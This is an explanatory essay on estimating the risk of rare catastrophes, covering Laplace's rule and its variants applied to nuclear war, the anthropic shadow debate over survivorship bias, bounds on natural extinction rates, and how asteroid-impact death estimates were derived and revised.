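Estimates from Laplace's rule depend on how the past is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other treats the decade as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or about 52 percent. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different priors, because giving equal weight to every possible chance of an earthquake per decade is not the same as giving equal weight to every possible chance per year.

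Sevilla and Erdil divide time ever more finely until the answer stops changing. After T years without an event, the chance of another t years without one becomes:

1/(1 + t/T)

Both seismologists would then estimate a probability of one half. For nuclear war, the correction hardly matters over a single year, since the formula gives 1 in 82 and Laplace's rule gives 1 in 83. It matters more when the forecast covers a period about as long as the record. If the whole 81 years count as one trial, Laplace's rule puts the chance of war in the next 81 years at one third, while the formula puts it at one half.

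Years may also be the wrong unit if most of the danger comes in crises. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put it at 1 in 100. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) averaged these estimates to get 21.3 percent, then lowered the figure to 11.5 percent to account for the peaceful outcome. He assumed that all the other Cold War crises combined carried about as much risk as a second Cuban crisis.

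If the record is treated as two crises rather than 81 years, it provides little evidence. Laplace's rule then gives a 25 percent chance of nuclear war in the next crisis, and the 95 percent upper bound is 78 percent. Lundgren put the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War at about 1.3 percent a year, counting near misses as well as crises, but not conventional wars that might have turned nuclear.

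### What counts as the event

An analyst also has to choose a reference class, the set of cases to treat as comparable. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated, among other things, the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Most who discussed a base rate said it was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer people than that. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they counted the two bombings separately. Some excluded the Second World War as an exception, which brought the rate back to zero. One team noted that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

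*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, which has happened once. Under Laplace's rule, one event in 82 years gives 2.4 percent a year, twice the earlier figure. Sevilla and Erdil would leave out an event that marks the start of the record, because a record that begins with Hiroshima must include it. But the record could equally begin with the first nuclear test, three weeks earlier, and then the bombing would count.

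There is a better reason to leave 1945 out when the question is about two nuclear-armed states. Japan could not retaliate, so its case provides little evidence about whether the fear of retaliation prevents wars. Including 1945 also requires changing the assumed death toll, because a class of events that contains Hiroshima cannot have 100 million deaths as its typical outcome. Multiplying the rate from one class by the death toll from another does not give the expected deaths for either.

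The same strictness would shorten the record, because two states could not have used nuclear weapons on each other before the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Removing the earlier years from the 81 raises Laplace's estimate only slightly, to 1.3 percent. Someone who thought the world had become safer when the Cold War ended might prefer to use only the 35 years since 1991. Laplace's rule would then give 2.7 percent, more than double the original estimate, even though they shortened the record because they believed the risk had fallen. With a shorter record, the estimate depends more on the prior, and Laplace's prior has a mean of 50 percent a year.

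### When the rate changes

All these calculations assume that the yearly chance stays the same. Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from baseball. The Cleveland Indians had won the World Series twice in 114 years, or 1.8 percent of the time, but in 2018 they had a good team and oddsmakers gave them about a 17 percent chance of winning that year. The chance of nuclear war likewise depends on who leads the nuclear states, how tense relations are and what other weapons are available.

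The rule of three can be adapted to a changing rate. If λ₁ is the expected number of wars in the first year, λ₂ in the second and so on, the chance of no war in 81 years is e^−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₈₁). This chance falls to 5 percent when the sum reaches 3, so 81 years without war put an upper bound of 3 on the sum, at 95 percent confidence. The bound limits the total risk over the period but shows little about how that risk was spread. If the sum were 3 and nine-tenths of it fell in nine years of crisis, each of those years could have carried a 26 percent chance of war. The record also does not limit next year's risk unless next year resembles the past ones.

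Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, estimated the nuclear danger to London soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. One member, Nuño Sempere, applied Laplace's rule to the years since 1953, which gave a 1.4 percent chance per year of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. He then halved it, noting in his code that Laplace "tends to overestimate stuff". The group's combined forecast was about 0.8 percent a year.

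A commenter objected that the estimate was close to the figure for an average month, and March 2022 was not an average month. Similarly, someone flying during a winter storm wouldn't rely on the overall rate of flight cancellations. The commenter wanted to compare the situation to the Cuban missile crisis and a handful of others. The reply was that it looked more like the invasions of Afghanistan, Georgia and Crimea. Both comparisons were reasonable, and there was no formula for choosing between them.

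### Imaginary catastrophes

A more basic objection is that these rules assign substantial risks to anything anyone can imagine. No nuclear war has ever started on a Monday, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of one at 1.2 percent a year. It gives the same figure for each of the other six days, which adds up to 8.4 percent a year, even though the rule gives only 1.2 percent when applied once to nuclear war on any day. It also gives 1.2 percent for an invasion from Mars, and applying it to 83 such catastrophes implies about one a year.

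This problem affects upper bounds less. The chance of a war starting on a Monday and the chance of one starting on any day of the week can both be at most 3.6 percent. But an estimate should not depend on how many categories we divide the same danger into.

Jeffreys objected to Laplace's rule because it gives too little weight to patterns that have never failed. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) quotes his complaint that its answer "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". He proposed reserving some probability for the pattern having no exceptions. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that an event is impossible and spread the other 50% evenly over all possible yearly chances, as Laplace did. After 81 years without the event, the odds that it is impossible are 82 to 1, and its yearly chance is about 1 in 6,900. If the event would kill 100 million people,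 expected deaths are about 14,500 a year, compared with about 1.2 million under Laplace's rule.

This seems right for Martians, though the estimate is still too high. It is harder to defend for nuclear war, since the weapons exist and could be used. Baum and colleagues mention the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's argument that deterrence makes the probability almost zero, and Scott Sagan's answer that accidents and false alarms could still cause a war. The record of 81 years without a nuclear war barely helps to decide between them. If the true annual chance is zero, that record was certain, and if it is 1 in 200, the record had a two-thirds chance, so it should shift the odds toward Waltz's view by a factor of only 1.5.

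### Letting background knowledge set the prior

The usual reply to the objection is that nobody should apply these rules to an event they know something about. Laplace himself said, right after his bet on the sunrise, that the odds were incomparably greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

Winkler and colleagues compare two contrast agents, substances that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients. The new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. Laplace's rule gives an estimated risk of 0.59 percent for the new agent, about four times that of the old one. But if the two were equally dangerous, there would be a 78 percent chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the trial gives no reason to think the new agent is worse.

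An informed prior can instead start from the old agent's risk of 0.15 percent, with a 95 percent chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients, none of whom had the event, the estimate falls to 0.022 percent and the upper limit to 0.11 percent, compared with 1.8 percent from the rule of three. The estimate falls this far because the prior carries only as much weight as 28 patients. Someone more confident that the two agents were alike would have stayed closer to 0.15 percent, so an informed prior requires a judgment about its strength as well as its average.

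For events in time, an analyst can start by asking what chance would have seemed sensible for the first year. Epoch AI describes how Tom Davidson did this for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, treating each calendar year as a trial. He based the first-year chance on comparable past cases instead of accepting Laplace's 50 percent. In the simplest version, a first-year chance of f becomes 1/(1/f + n) after n clean years. For nuclear war, this gives:

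| Chance of war in the first year, judged beforehand | Yearly chance after 81 clean years | Expected deaths a year, at 100 million per war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 83 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 91 | 1.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 181 | 550,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,081 | 93,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,081 | 9,900 |

After 81 years without the event, someone who first put its annual probability at 1 in 2 and someone who put it at 1 in 10 now nearly agree, because the record is strong evidence against both estimates. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 has hardly changed their estimate, because 81 years is too short to test a probability that low.

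People who study the risk of nuclear war usually estimate it to be lower than Laplace's rule implies, which is about 20 percent over two decades. In a survey by the Open Nuclear Network (2024), the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 1 percent. Part of the gap between these figures and Laplace's arises because the survey question excluded wars that killed fewer people. Rethink Priorities combined history with the views of experts and forecasters, and estimated the chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1 percent a year and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38 percent a year.

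Some scholars would rather not give a number. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a 2022 commentary, argues that past frequency is no guide to so rare an event, that nobody can determine whose subjective estimate is right, and that analysts should study the paths to war instead. The philosopher John Norton objects to Laplace's rule on related grounds, arguing that precise probabilities are justified only when the facts of the case are precise enough to support them. Both are right that a very precise estimate is unjustified. But a government that has to divide money between road safety and arms control will weigh the two risks anyway, and without an estimate it may assume that an event that has never happened carries no risk.

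A rough number can still be useful. Hellman points out that if deterrence failed at a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, the risk would be acceptable, but at 1 percent a year a child born today would more likely than not see a nuclear war in their lifetime. Suppose an analyst can say only that the annual chance of nuclear war is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Over an 85-year life, the chance is then between 8 and 57 percent. At 100 million deaths per war, the expected toll is between 100,000 and 1 million deaths a year, or from about a tenth of the road toll to most of it.

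## Whether our own survival biases the record

The estimates for nuclear war relied on 81 years without such a war. But if a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone alive to check the record would find no war in it, whether the risk had been tiny or enormous. Some scientists and philosophers conclude that such a record proves very little, and that risk estimates based on it will be too low.

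*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is the best-known version of this argument. The anthropic shadow is the range of past catastrophes that nobody could have observed, because they would have prevented observers from existing. In the paper's main example, the true risk is 5.5 times the estimate from the historical record, an error that would badly distort any comparison of yearly deaths. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) replies that analysts need no correction. The reply is convincing, but it depends on a disputed choice about how people should reason from their own existence.

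### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Ćirković and colleagues consider a single period, such as a million years, and a single kind of catastrophe, such as a volcanic eruption as large as the one at Toba, in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. P is the chance that the eruption happens during the period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. People can be alive at the end of the period in two ways. Either there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and humanity survived, which has probability PQ. By Bayes's rule, the chance that an eruption happened, given that people are alive, is:

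PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing the true chance P by this figure gives what they call the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the result is 0.55/0.1, or 5.5. If 1,000 inhabited planets all faced these odds, about 500 would have an eruption, and 450 of those would lose their inhabitants. A survey of the 550 planets still inhabited would find past eruptions on 50 of them, or about 9 percent, although eruptions happened on half of the original 1,000.

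The factor is 1 when humanity is sure to survive, and it cannot exceed 1/Q. It comes closest to that limit for rare events. With Q still at 0.1, lowering P to 0.01 raises the factor to 9.9. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without bound. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

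The algebra is correct, but Ćirković and colleagues use it to work out what survivors will probably find in the record given a known risk, while an analyst needs to infer an unknown risk from the record.

### Which hazards the argument covers

Ćirković and colleagues apply their argument to hazards that could have wiped out humans or their ancestors, remain uncertain, and have frequencies estimated mainly from traces on Earth. They list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and very strong solar flares. They expect less bias where the evidence comes from beyond Earth. Astronomers can watch stars explode in other galaxies and count asteroids directly, and they know enough about the Sun's neighbourhood to say that a passing black hole is very unlikely to destroy the Earth. Deep history generally holds little information about man-made hazards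 in the first place.

Ćirković and colleagues plot the known impact craters by size and age to show a possible sign of the shadow. Hardly any are both very large and recent, and the one clear exception is Chicxulub, the 65-million-year-old crater linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs. They argue that nobody could find traces of a 100-kilometre object that struck in the last million years, because nobody would be here to look. This is true, but the chart would look much the same if giant impacts were rare, since the recent past is a small part of the Earth's history. In *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader saw only "a few widely scattered huge events" and better detail on the small ones.

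Other readers there suggested comparing the Earth with the Moon, where a large impact would not have prevented anyone from existing. If craters on both showed the same pattern of sizes, the bias would have to be small. Ćirković and colleagues accept the principle but point out that scientists cannot yet date many lunar craters precisely, and that most of the large ones come from an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago.

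The Toba eruption also may not have been a narrow escape for humanity. Ćirković and colleagues mention a hypothesis that it cut the human population to about 1,000, but Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, review evidence against it. Some climate records from Africa show no severe volcanic winter, communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great apes show no population crash at the time. A brief disaster followed by a quick recovery remains possible. But if, for example, humanity would survive an eruption like Toba nine times in ten, the overconfidence factor could never exceed 1.11.

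Selection could even exaggerate some risks. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, notes that mass extinctions clear the way for new kinds of animal. A much larger impact at Chicxulub would have prevented humans from evolving, and a much smaller one might have too. Any species that studies its own origins should therefore expect to find enough upheaval in its past to have allowed it to evolve, even if such upheavals are rarer than its record implies.

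### Two bounds designed to avoid the bias

Before the 2010 paper, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had looked for a bound that did not depend on the Earth's survival. They considered events that would permanently sterilise a planet, including vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. They did not find it reassuring that life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, arguing that a typical region of space might still be sterilised every 10,000 years and that ours might have been extraordinarily lucky.

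They could check most of the dangers on their list against objects whose destruction would have left us alive. If a planet had collapsed into a black hole, it would still pull on the orbits of the other planets, and astronomers would have detected it. This has therefore not happened to any planet from Mercury to Neptune in 4.6 billion years. Many stars more than ten billion years old have also survived. The check does not work for vacuum decay, which would arrive at the same moment as the light from whatever it had destroyed, so anyone still alive would see nothing wrong in the sky.

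Tegmark and Bostrom therefore turned to the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions of space would last long enough to produce late ones. Let τ be the average time between such events. The chance that a region survives until a planet forms there at time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, a planet that formed four billion years before the Earth would have been about 55 times as likely to form before a sterilising event. If τ were ten billion years, it would have been only 1.5 times as likely. The time that life then takes to produce observers does not change these ratios, because it lowers the chance of survival by the same factor for early and late planets.

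They combined this formula with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. If τ were below 1.1 billion years, observers would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding that their planet had formed as late as the Earth did. This limits sterilising events to at most about one per billion years with 99.9 percent confidence, or one per 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence. Small changes in the planet-formation model would change these figures only slightly. The bounds cover only permanent sterilisation by causes unrelated to human activity, so they place no limit on the risk of nuclear war or engineered diseases.

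Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead used the age of humanity to limit the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of. If extinction has a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. A species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long at a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, and a one-in-ten chance at 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the higher rate as almost certainly too high and the lower one as a likely upper bound. The rule of three, which uses 95 percent confidence, gives an upper bound of 1 in 67,000.

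| Record | Starting point | Yearly rate at which survival has about a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly rate at which it has about a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years | Older fossils from Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years | Origin of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

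They then tested whether the anthropic shadow could undermine these bounds. Perhaps humans needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, so anyone able to date fossils would necessarily find a long history. In their simplest model, the ability to study the past appears by chance at a constant rate. Even if it normally took billions of years to appear, the bounds would less than double. If extinction usually came within about 1,000 years, the few species that developed science would also have done so within about 1,000 years, and they would find a short record. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate.

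The bounds fail only if early science was practically impossible, for example if it always took exactly 200,000 years. Every species with scientists would then have a record at least that long, however dangerous its planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because human development has been uneven. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

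They also compared their bounds with evidence that depends less on human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and one of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. All of this is consistent with a low natural risk, but it doesn't put a limit on risks that have grown since our ancestors' time. A disease of natural origin could now pose a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 only if modern conditions, such as air travel, had made it at least 14 times as dangerous.

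### Survival as evidence

Thomas argues that both teams were correcting an error that did not exist. In his view, if we take our survival for granted, we should estimate a true rate somewhat above the recorded frequency. But our long survival is also evidence that potentially fatal events are rare, which lowers the estimate. The two effects cancel, so the best estimate is close to the recorded frequency.

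A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose a planet's record covers ten periods and contains one eruption, which its inhabitants survived. The chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11, the two figures in the 2010 example. If the true chance is p and the chance of surviving an eruption is q, the probability of this record is:

10 × p × (1 − p)⁹ × q

The 10 is there because the eruption could have happened in any of the ten periods. With p = 1/11, the formula gives 0.386q. With p = 1/2, it gives 0.0098q. The record is therefore about 39 times as likely if p is 1/11 as it is if p is 1/2. The chance of surviving an eruption, q, multiplies both figures, so it cancels out of the comparison.

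The same evidence can be split into what the inhabitants learn from being alive and what they learn from then looking at the rocks.

| Chance of surviving an eruption | Odds from having survived ten periods | Odds from then finding one eruption | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Even | 39 to 1 for the low rate | 39 to 1 for the low rate |
| 1 in 10 | 168 to 1 for the low rate | 4.3 to 1 for the high rate | 39 to 1 for the low rate |
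| 1 in 100 | 361 to 1 for the low rate | 9.1 to 1 for the high rate | 39 to 1 for the low rate |

The third column shows the anthropic shadow. If eruptions usually kill everyone, survivors will find few even on a dangerous planet, so one eruption in ten periods is about what a survivor would expect at a rate of 1/2. But very few dangerous planets have survivors, and Thomas compares ignoring this to trusting a negative medical test without asking how common the disease is.

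Counting planets gives the same result. If there are 1,000 planets at each rate and one eruption in ten spares the inhabitants, then after ten periods about 426 of the safer planets are still inhabited, compared with two or three of the dangerous ones. Among these inhabited planets, about 39 safer ones and one dangerous one have exactly one past eruption. If the inhabitants of those planets all estimate their planet's rate at 1/11, almost all of them are right.

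They would be wrong to assume that other planets are equally safe. The average rate across the original 2,000 planets was about 30 percent, and nearly all the planets that kept their inhabitants were safer than that. Ćirković's 2007 paper was largely about the wider question of whether the Earth's history is typical of habitable planets, and selection is a serious problem there. But someone comparing yearly deaths from natural hazards on Earth needs only the Earth's own rate.

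The 2010 paper contains a more general model that supports Thomas. Ćirković and colleagues suppose that N disasters could have happened, each with probability α, and that each would have been lethal with probability β. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is then:

C(N, k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)ᵏ

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k disasters from N. Ćirković and colleagues give every value of α and β equal weight at the start. Because β appears in a separate factor, it does not affect the estimate of α, which averages (k + 1)/(N + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, with no correction for lethality. They do not draw that conclusion, but it follows from their formula.

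Events that nobody could survive need no special treatment either. Ten periods without an eruption that would certainly have killed everyone are about 395 times as likely if the rate is 1/11 per period as if it is 1/2. Likewise, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly chance of nuclear war stays at 3.6 percent even if nobody could have survived such a war.

### A coin, a dog and a Martian

The calculation assumes that people may treat their own survival like any other evidence, which defenders of the shadow deny. They argue that a dead person cannot observe anything, so living people were certain to find themselves alive. Thomas answers with a series of cases that begins with an ordinary coin and ends with human extinction.

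Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Each time his dog sees heads, there is a known chance that she will bark, but she never does. Her silence alone would suggest that there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted them. Given that count, she is equally likely to stay quiet whether the coin is fair or biased, so he can ignore her silence and use the frequency he observed.

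Thomas's Supervolcano case replaces heads with eruptions and barking with extinction. The Earth has one inhabitant per generation, and an eruption may end all life before each generation. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows how deadly eruptions are and can see from the rocks how often they have happened, but he does not know the underlying chance of an eruption. Unlike Jacob, he could never have observed the fatal outcome, which here is extinction.

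Thomas therefore adds Jill, who lives on Mars at the same time as Jack and is in no danger from eruptions on Earth. Jill would have been able to see if the Earth had been sterilised, but she finds that it has had some eruptions, none of them fatal. She should therefore estimate the rate as Jacob does. Suppose that she and Jack then share everything they know about the history of both planets, including the fact that both of them exist. The only difference left between them is that one is Jack and the other is Jill. That is no more likely at one rate of eruptions than at another, so Jack should accept Jill's estimate.

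Whether a group of survivors is informative depends on how the group was chosen. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher finds ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This proves nothing about the diet, because the researcher selected people who had already lived to 100. If the researcher had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be excellent evidence for the diet. Thomas argues that nobody can simply assume humanity is like the first group.

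If Thomas is right, the two earlier bounds were too cautious. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that observers had evolved and based their bound only on the Earth's late formation. Thomas also counts the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang without vacuum decay here, which raises the minimum average time between events from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years at the same 95 percent level. For Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, the adjustment for observers becomes unnecessary and their original bounds stand. The practical difference is small in both cases. Even a reader who rejects Thomas's argument can keep a bound of about one sterilising event per billion years.

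### What remains in dispute

The remaining disagreement is mostly about self-locating evidence, meaning information about who, where or when one is, rather than what the world contains. Suppose a person knows that the world has either 10 people or 100, and that one of them is called Jacob, but does not know which person they are. If they then learn that they are Jacob, this favours the small world by 10 to 1, because the chance of being Jacob was 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one. Such reasoning leads to the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in human history suggests that few people will come after us.

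Such reasoning creates trouble for Jill, because the number of people who ever live depends on whether eruptions kill everyone. Thomas would keep the ordinary rule that someone who knows the chance of heads should expect heads with that probability, and apply it to Jill as well as Jacob. He accepts whatever follows for a person who has no idea who they are. He expects this step to be controversial, but if we reject it, any coin toss that might affect how many people are born would need its own theory of probability.

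Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already made much of the case against the shadow, and found two assumptions that together would restore it. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that some observers survive whatever the rate of catastrophe. The second is that we should think of ourselves as drawn at random only from observers at the same stage of their planet's history as us. Under these assumptions our survival carries no information, which leaves only the third column of the table above, and the shadow returns.

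The universe may well contain many inhabited planets, but the restriction to one stage of history is hard to justify. "The same stage" is also ambiguous, since it could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, 3.7 billion years after life begins, or 100,000 years after the first language. If we include observers from other stages, survival counts as evidence again. The doomsday argument may still apply, but it would raise the estimated risk of extinction from any cause, regardless of how many craters or ash layers geologists have found. Crisford adds that Bostrom, a co-author of the 2010 paper, rejected the doomsday argument in an earlier book because its conclusion depends too heavily on which observers one includes, a standard by which the anthropic shadow also fails.

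The simplest defence of the shadow is that we should never be surprised to exist. Crisford tests it with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. On this defence, the player has learned nothing about which gun it is, and might as well switch guns for a second round. But a player who plans to switch has to survive the dangerous gun once, so the chance of living through both rounds is about 1 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 2 for a player who keeps the same gun. Jonas Moss, who had defended the shadow in the comments on Crisford's post, conceded that it looked incoherent to assume survival when learning about the guns but not when choosing between them, and later withdrew his defence.

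The idea still has informal supporters. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people can only notice that a prophet of doom was wrong if they survive, so failed prophecies should not reassure us much. A sceptical reader replied that the argument is weak when applied to asteroids, supervolcanoes and perhaps nuclear weapons. Thomas's paper is a working paper and appears to have no published reply from 2025 or 2026. The question remains open, but anyone who wants to correct the record for survival bias now has to explain why our survival should not count as evidence.

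### Using a record that only survivors could keep

An analyst should estimate the rate from the whole record, including the years of survival, and not multiply the result by an overconfidence factor. The usual cautions about short records and changing rates still apply. Where possible, the analyst should also check the estimate against evidence that would exist even if humanity did not, such as lunar craters or the lifespans of other species.

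Any correction for survival bias is at most a factor of 1/Q. As an illustration, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would lead to human extinction, which makes Q 0.999 and the largest possible correction about a tenth of one percent. Even if half of all nuclear wars killed everyone, the correction would be at most a factor of two, about the same as the gap between the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates. The correction can be large only for events that humanity would be very unlikely to survive.

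The anthropic shadow can hide only events that would have left no observers. It cannot explain why lesser disasters are missing from the record, because survivors would have recorded them. If someone predicted that a war would kill 100 million people by a certain date and no such war happened, the prediction was wrong.

Smaller disasters also provide evidence about the largest ones. Suppose a hazard follows a power law with an exponent of 1, so that an event ten times as deadly is a tenth as common. If it threatened to kill nearly all of the world's eight billion people once every 1,000 years, it should kill at least 80 million about once every ten years. Survivors would remember those events, so the lack of any record of them would be strong evidence that the estimate for the largest ones is too high. This check doesn't work for hazards such as vacuum decay, which have no smaller version.

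## Asteroids: estimating a risk without recorded deaths

Astronomers can count asteroids without waiting for one to hit the Earth, so they can estimate a yearly death toll for a hazard that has killed almost nobody on record. Because the count does not depend on the Earth's history, the anthropic shadow hardly affects it. According to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the estimate requires the orbits and masses of undiscovered asteroids and the damage they would do wherever they landed. Astronomers have good evidence on the orbits and masses, but the damage is much harder to estimate.

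### Counting asteroids nobody has seen

By January 2025 astronomers had found 11,186 near-Earth asteroids that were probably at least 140 metres wide. The sizes are approximate because astronomers estimate most of them from brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one.

Researchers estimate how many asteroids they have missed by working out which ones a telescope should have detected, given their size, distance and position relative to the Sun. If the telescope would detect only a quarter of the asteroids of some type and it detected 50, there are probably about 200. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) describes a method that fits a model of the whole population to a survey's detections over millions of trials. Comparing the fitted population with the catalogue gives the fraction already found. Accidental rediscoveries also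 help, because if a telescope keeps detecting known asteroids, there are probably few left to find.

Multiplying the number of asteroids by the chance that each one hits the Earth gives an impact rate. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a recent population model, puts the average interval between impacts at 570,000 to 660,000 years for asteroids wider than a kilometre, and at 19,000 to 24,000 years for those wider than 140 metres. Lunar craters provide a separate check. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) took its rates from craters that had built up on the lunar plains over three billion years, and these rates agreed well with the telescope counts for objects wider than about 100 metres.

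### From an impact to a death toll

For impacts too small to disturb the climate, Morrison and colleagues treat the asteroid as a bomb. They based the area of destruction on the Tunguska explosion of 1908, which flattened a large area of Siberian forest, and assumed one person for every five hectares of land. An impact on land with the energy of Y megatons of TNT then kills, on average:

N = 2,000 × Y^(2/3)

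This gives 43,000 deaths for a 100-megaton impact and 4.3 million for a 100,000-megaton one. An impact the size of Tunguska would kill about 14,000 people on average, though most would strike uninhabited places, as the 1908 impact did.

At 500,000 megatons the formula gives about 13 million deaths, but dust in the stratosphere would be a greater danger than the blast. It would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world, and few countries store a year's food. Morrison and colleagues define a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and they therefore set the threshold at about this energy. They expected an impact this large about once every 500,000 years.

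Chapman (2002), in *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, puts the threshold at an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide, and suggests that such an impact might kill a quarter of the world's population. With six billion people and one impact in 500,000 years, the average is:

(1/500,000) × (¼ × 6,000,000,000) = 3,000 deaths a year

Counts of asteroids and craters suggest that an impact killing 1.5 billion people happens in about one year in 500,000. That averages 3,000 deaths a year, though almost every year has none. If the estimate relied only on 5,000 years of history without such an impact, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one impact in about 1,700 years, or 900,000 deaths a year, which is 300 times higher.

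The figure of 3,000 is very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how large an impact it would take to starve a quarter of humanity. Morrison and colleagues thought the energy threshold could be ten times lower or higher. In the size distribution from *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman 2004), asteroids become about five times as common when the diameter halves. A tenfold change in the energy threshold therefore changes the frequency by a factor of about six, so the average could be anywhere from 500 to 18,000 deaths a year. This assumes that the impact kills exactly a quarter of humanity.

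By comparison, estimates of the number of asteroids wider than a kilometre ranged only from about 700 to 1,300. Chapman complained that researchers had published many papers on that number but had studied the environmental effects of an impact far less, and had barely studied how societies would cope.

### How the average fell

| Estimate | Deaths a year | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman and Morrison, 1990s | About 3,000 | |
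| NASA team in 2003, ignoring the search | 1,090 (range 363 to 3,209) | Fewer large asteroids, and a higher threshold for global effects |
| Same team's forecast for about 2008 | 155 (range 36 to 813) | Astronomers expected to have found 90 percent of asteroids wider than a kilometre |
| Alan Harris, in the 2010 report | 91 | More discoveries and revised estimates |

The second and third rows come from Chapman's summary of the NASA team's work. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, traces the last step, from about 150 to 91.

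The drop from 3,000 to about 1,000 came from revised assumptions, not from finding potentially dangerous asteroids and ruling out impacts. The drop from about 1,000 to 155 depended on that search. The final drop, to below 155, probably had both causes. Astronomers had found 85 percent of large asteroids by 2010, slightly less than the forecast of 155 had assumed, so discoveries alone cannot explain the lower estimate.

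The search for large asteroids lowered the estimated risk of an impact only by revealing where they were going. The National Research Council estimated that about 940 asteroids are wider than a kilometre. At 1.6 impacts per million years, the chance that one of them hits the Earth within a century is about 1 in 6,000. Once the 800 or so known asteroids are ruled out, the chance of an impact from the other 140 is about 1 in 42,000.

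The search could also have raised the estimate. If it had found that one of the 800 asteroids was certain to hit Earth in fifty years and kill 1.5 billion people, the estimate would have jumped to 30 million deaths a year over that period, unless someone could deflect the asteroid. Before a search begins, the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the current estimate, so a small chance of an enormous rise balanced the very likely fall.

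The discoveries also raised the share of expected deaths that come from impacts without global effects. It was less than 10 percent before the search and is 43 percent in the later forecast (67 of 155 deaths), because astronomers had found far fewer of the smaller asteroids. The forecast is temporary, since astronomers have ruled out impacts by the known asteroids only for about the next century.

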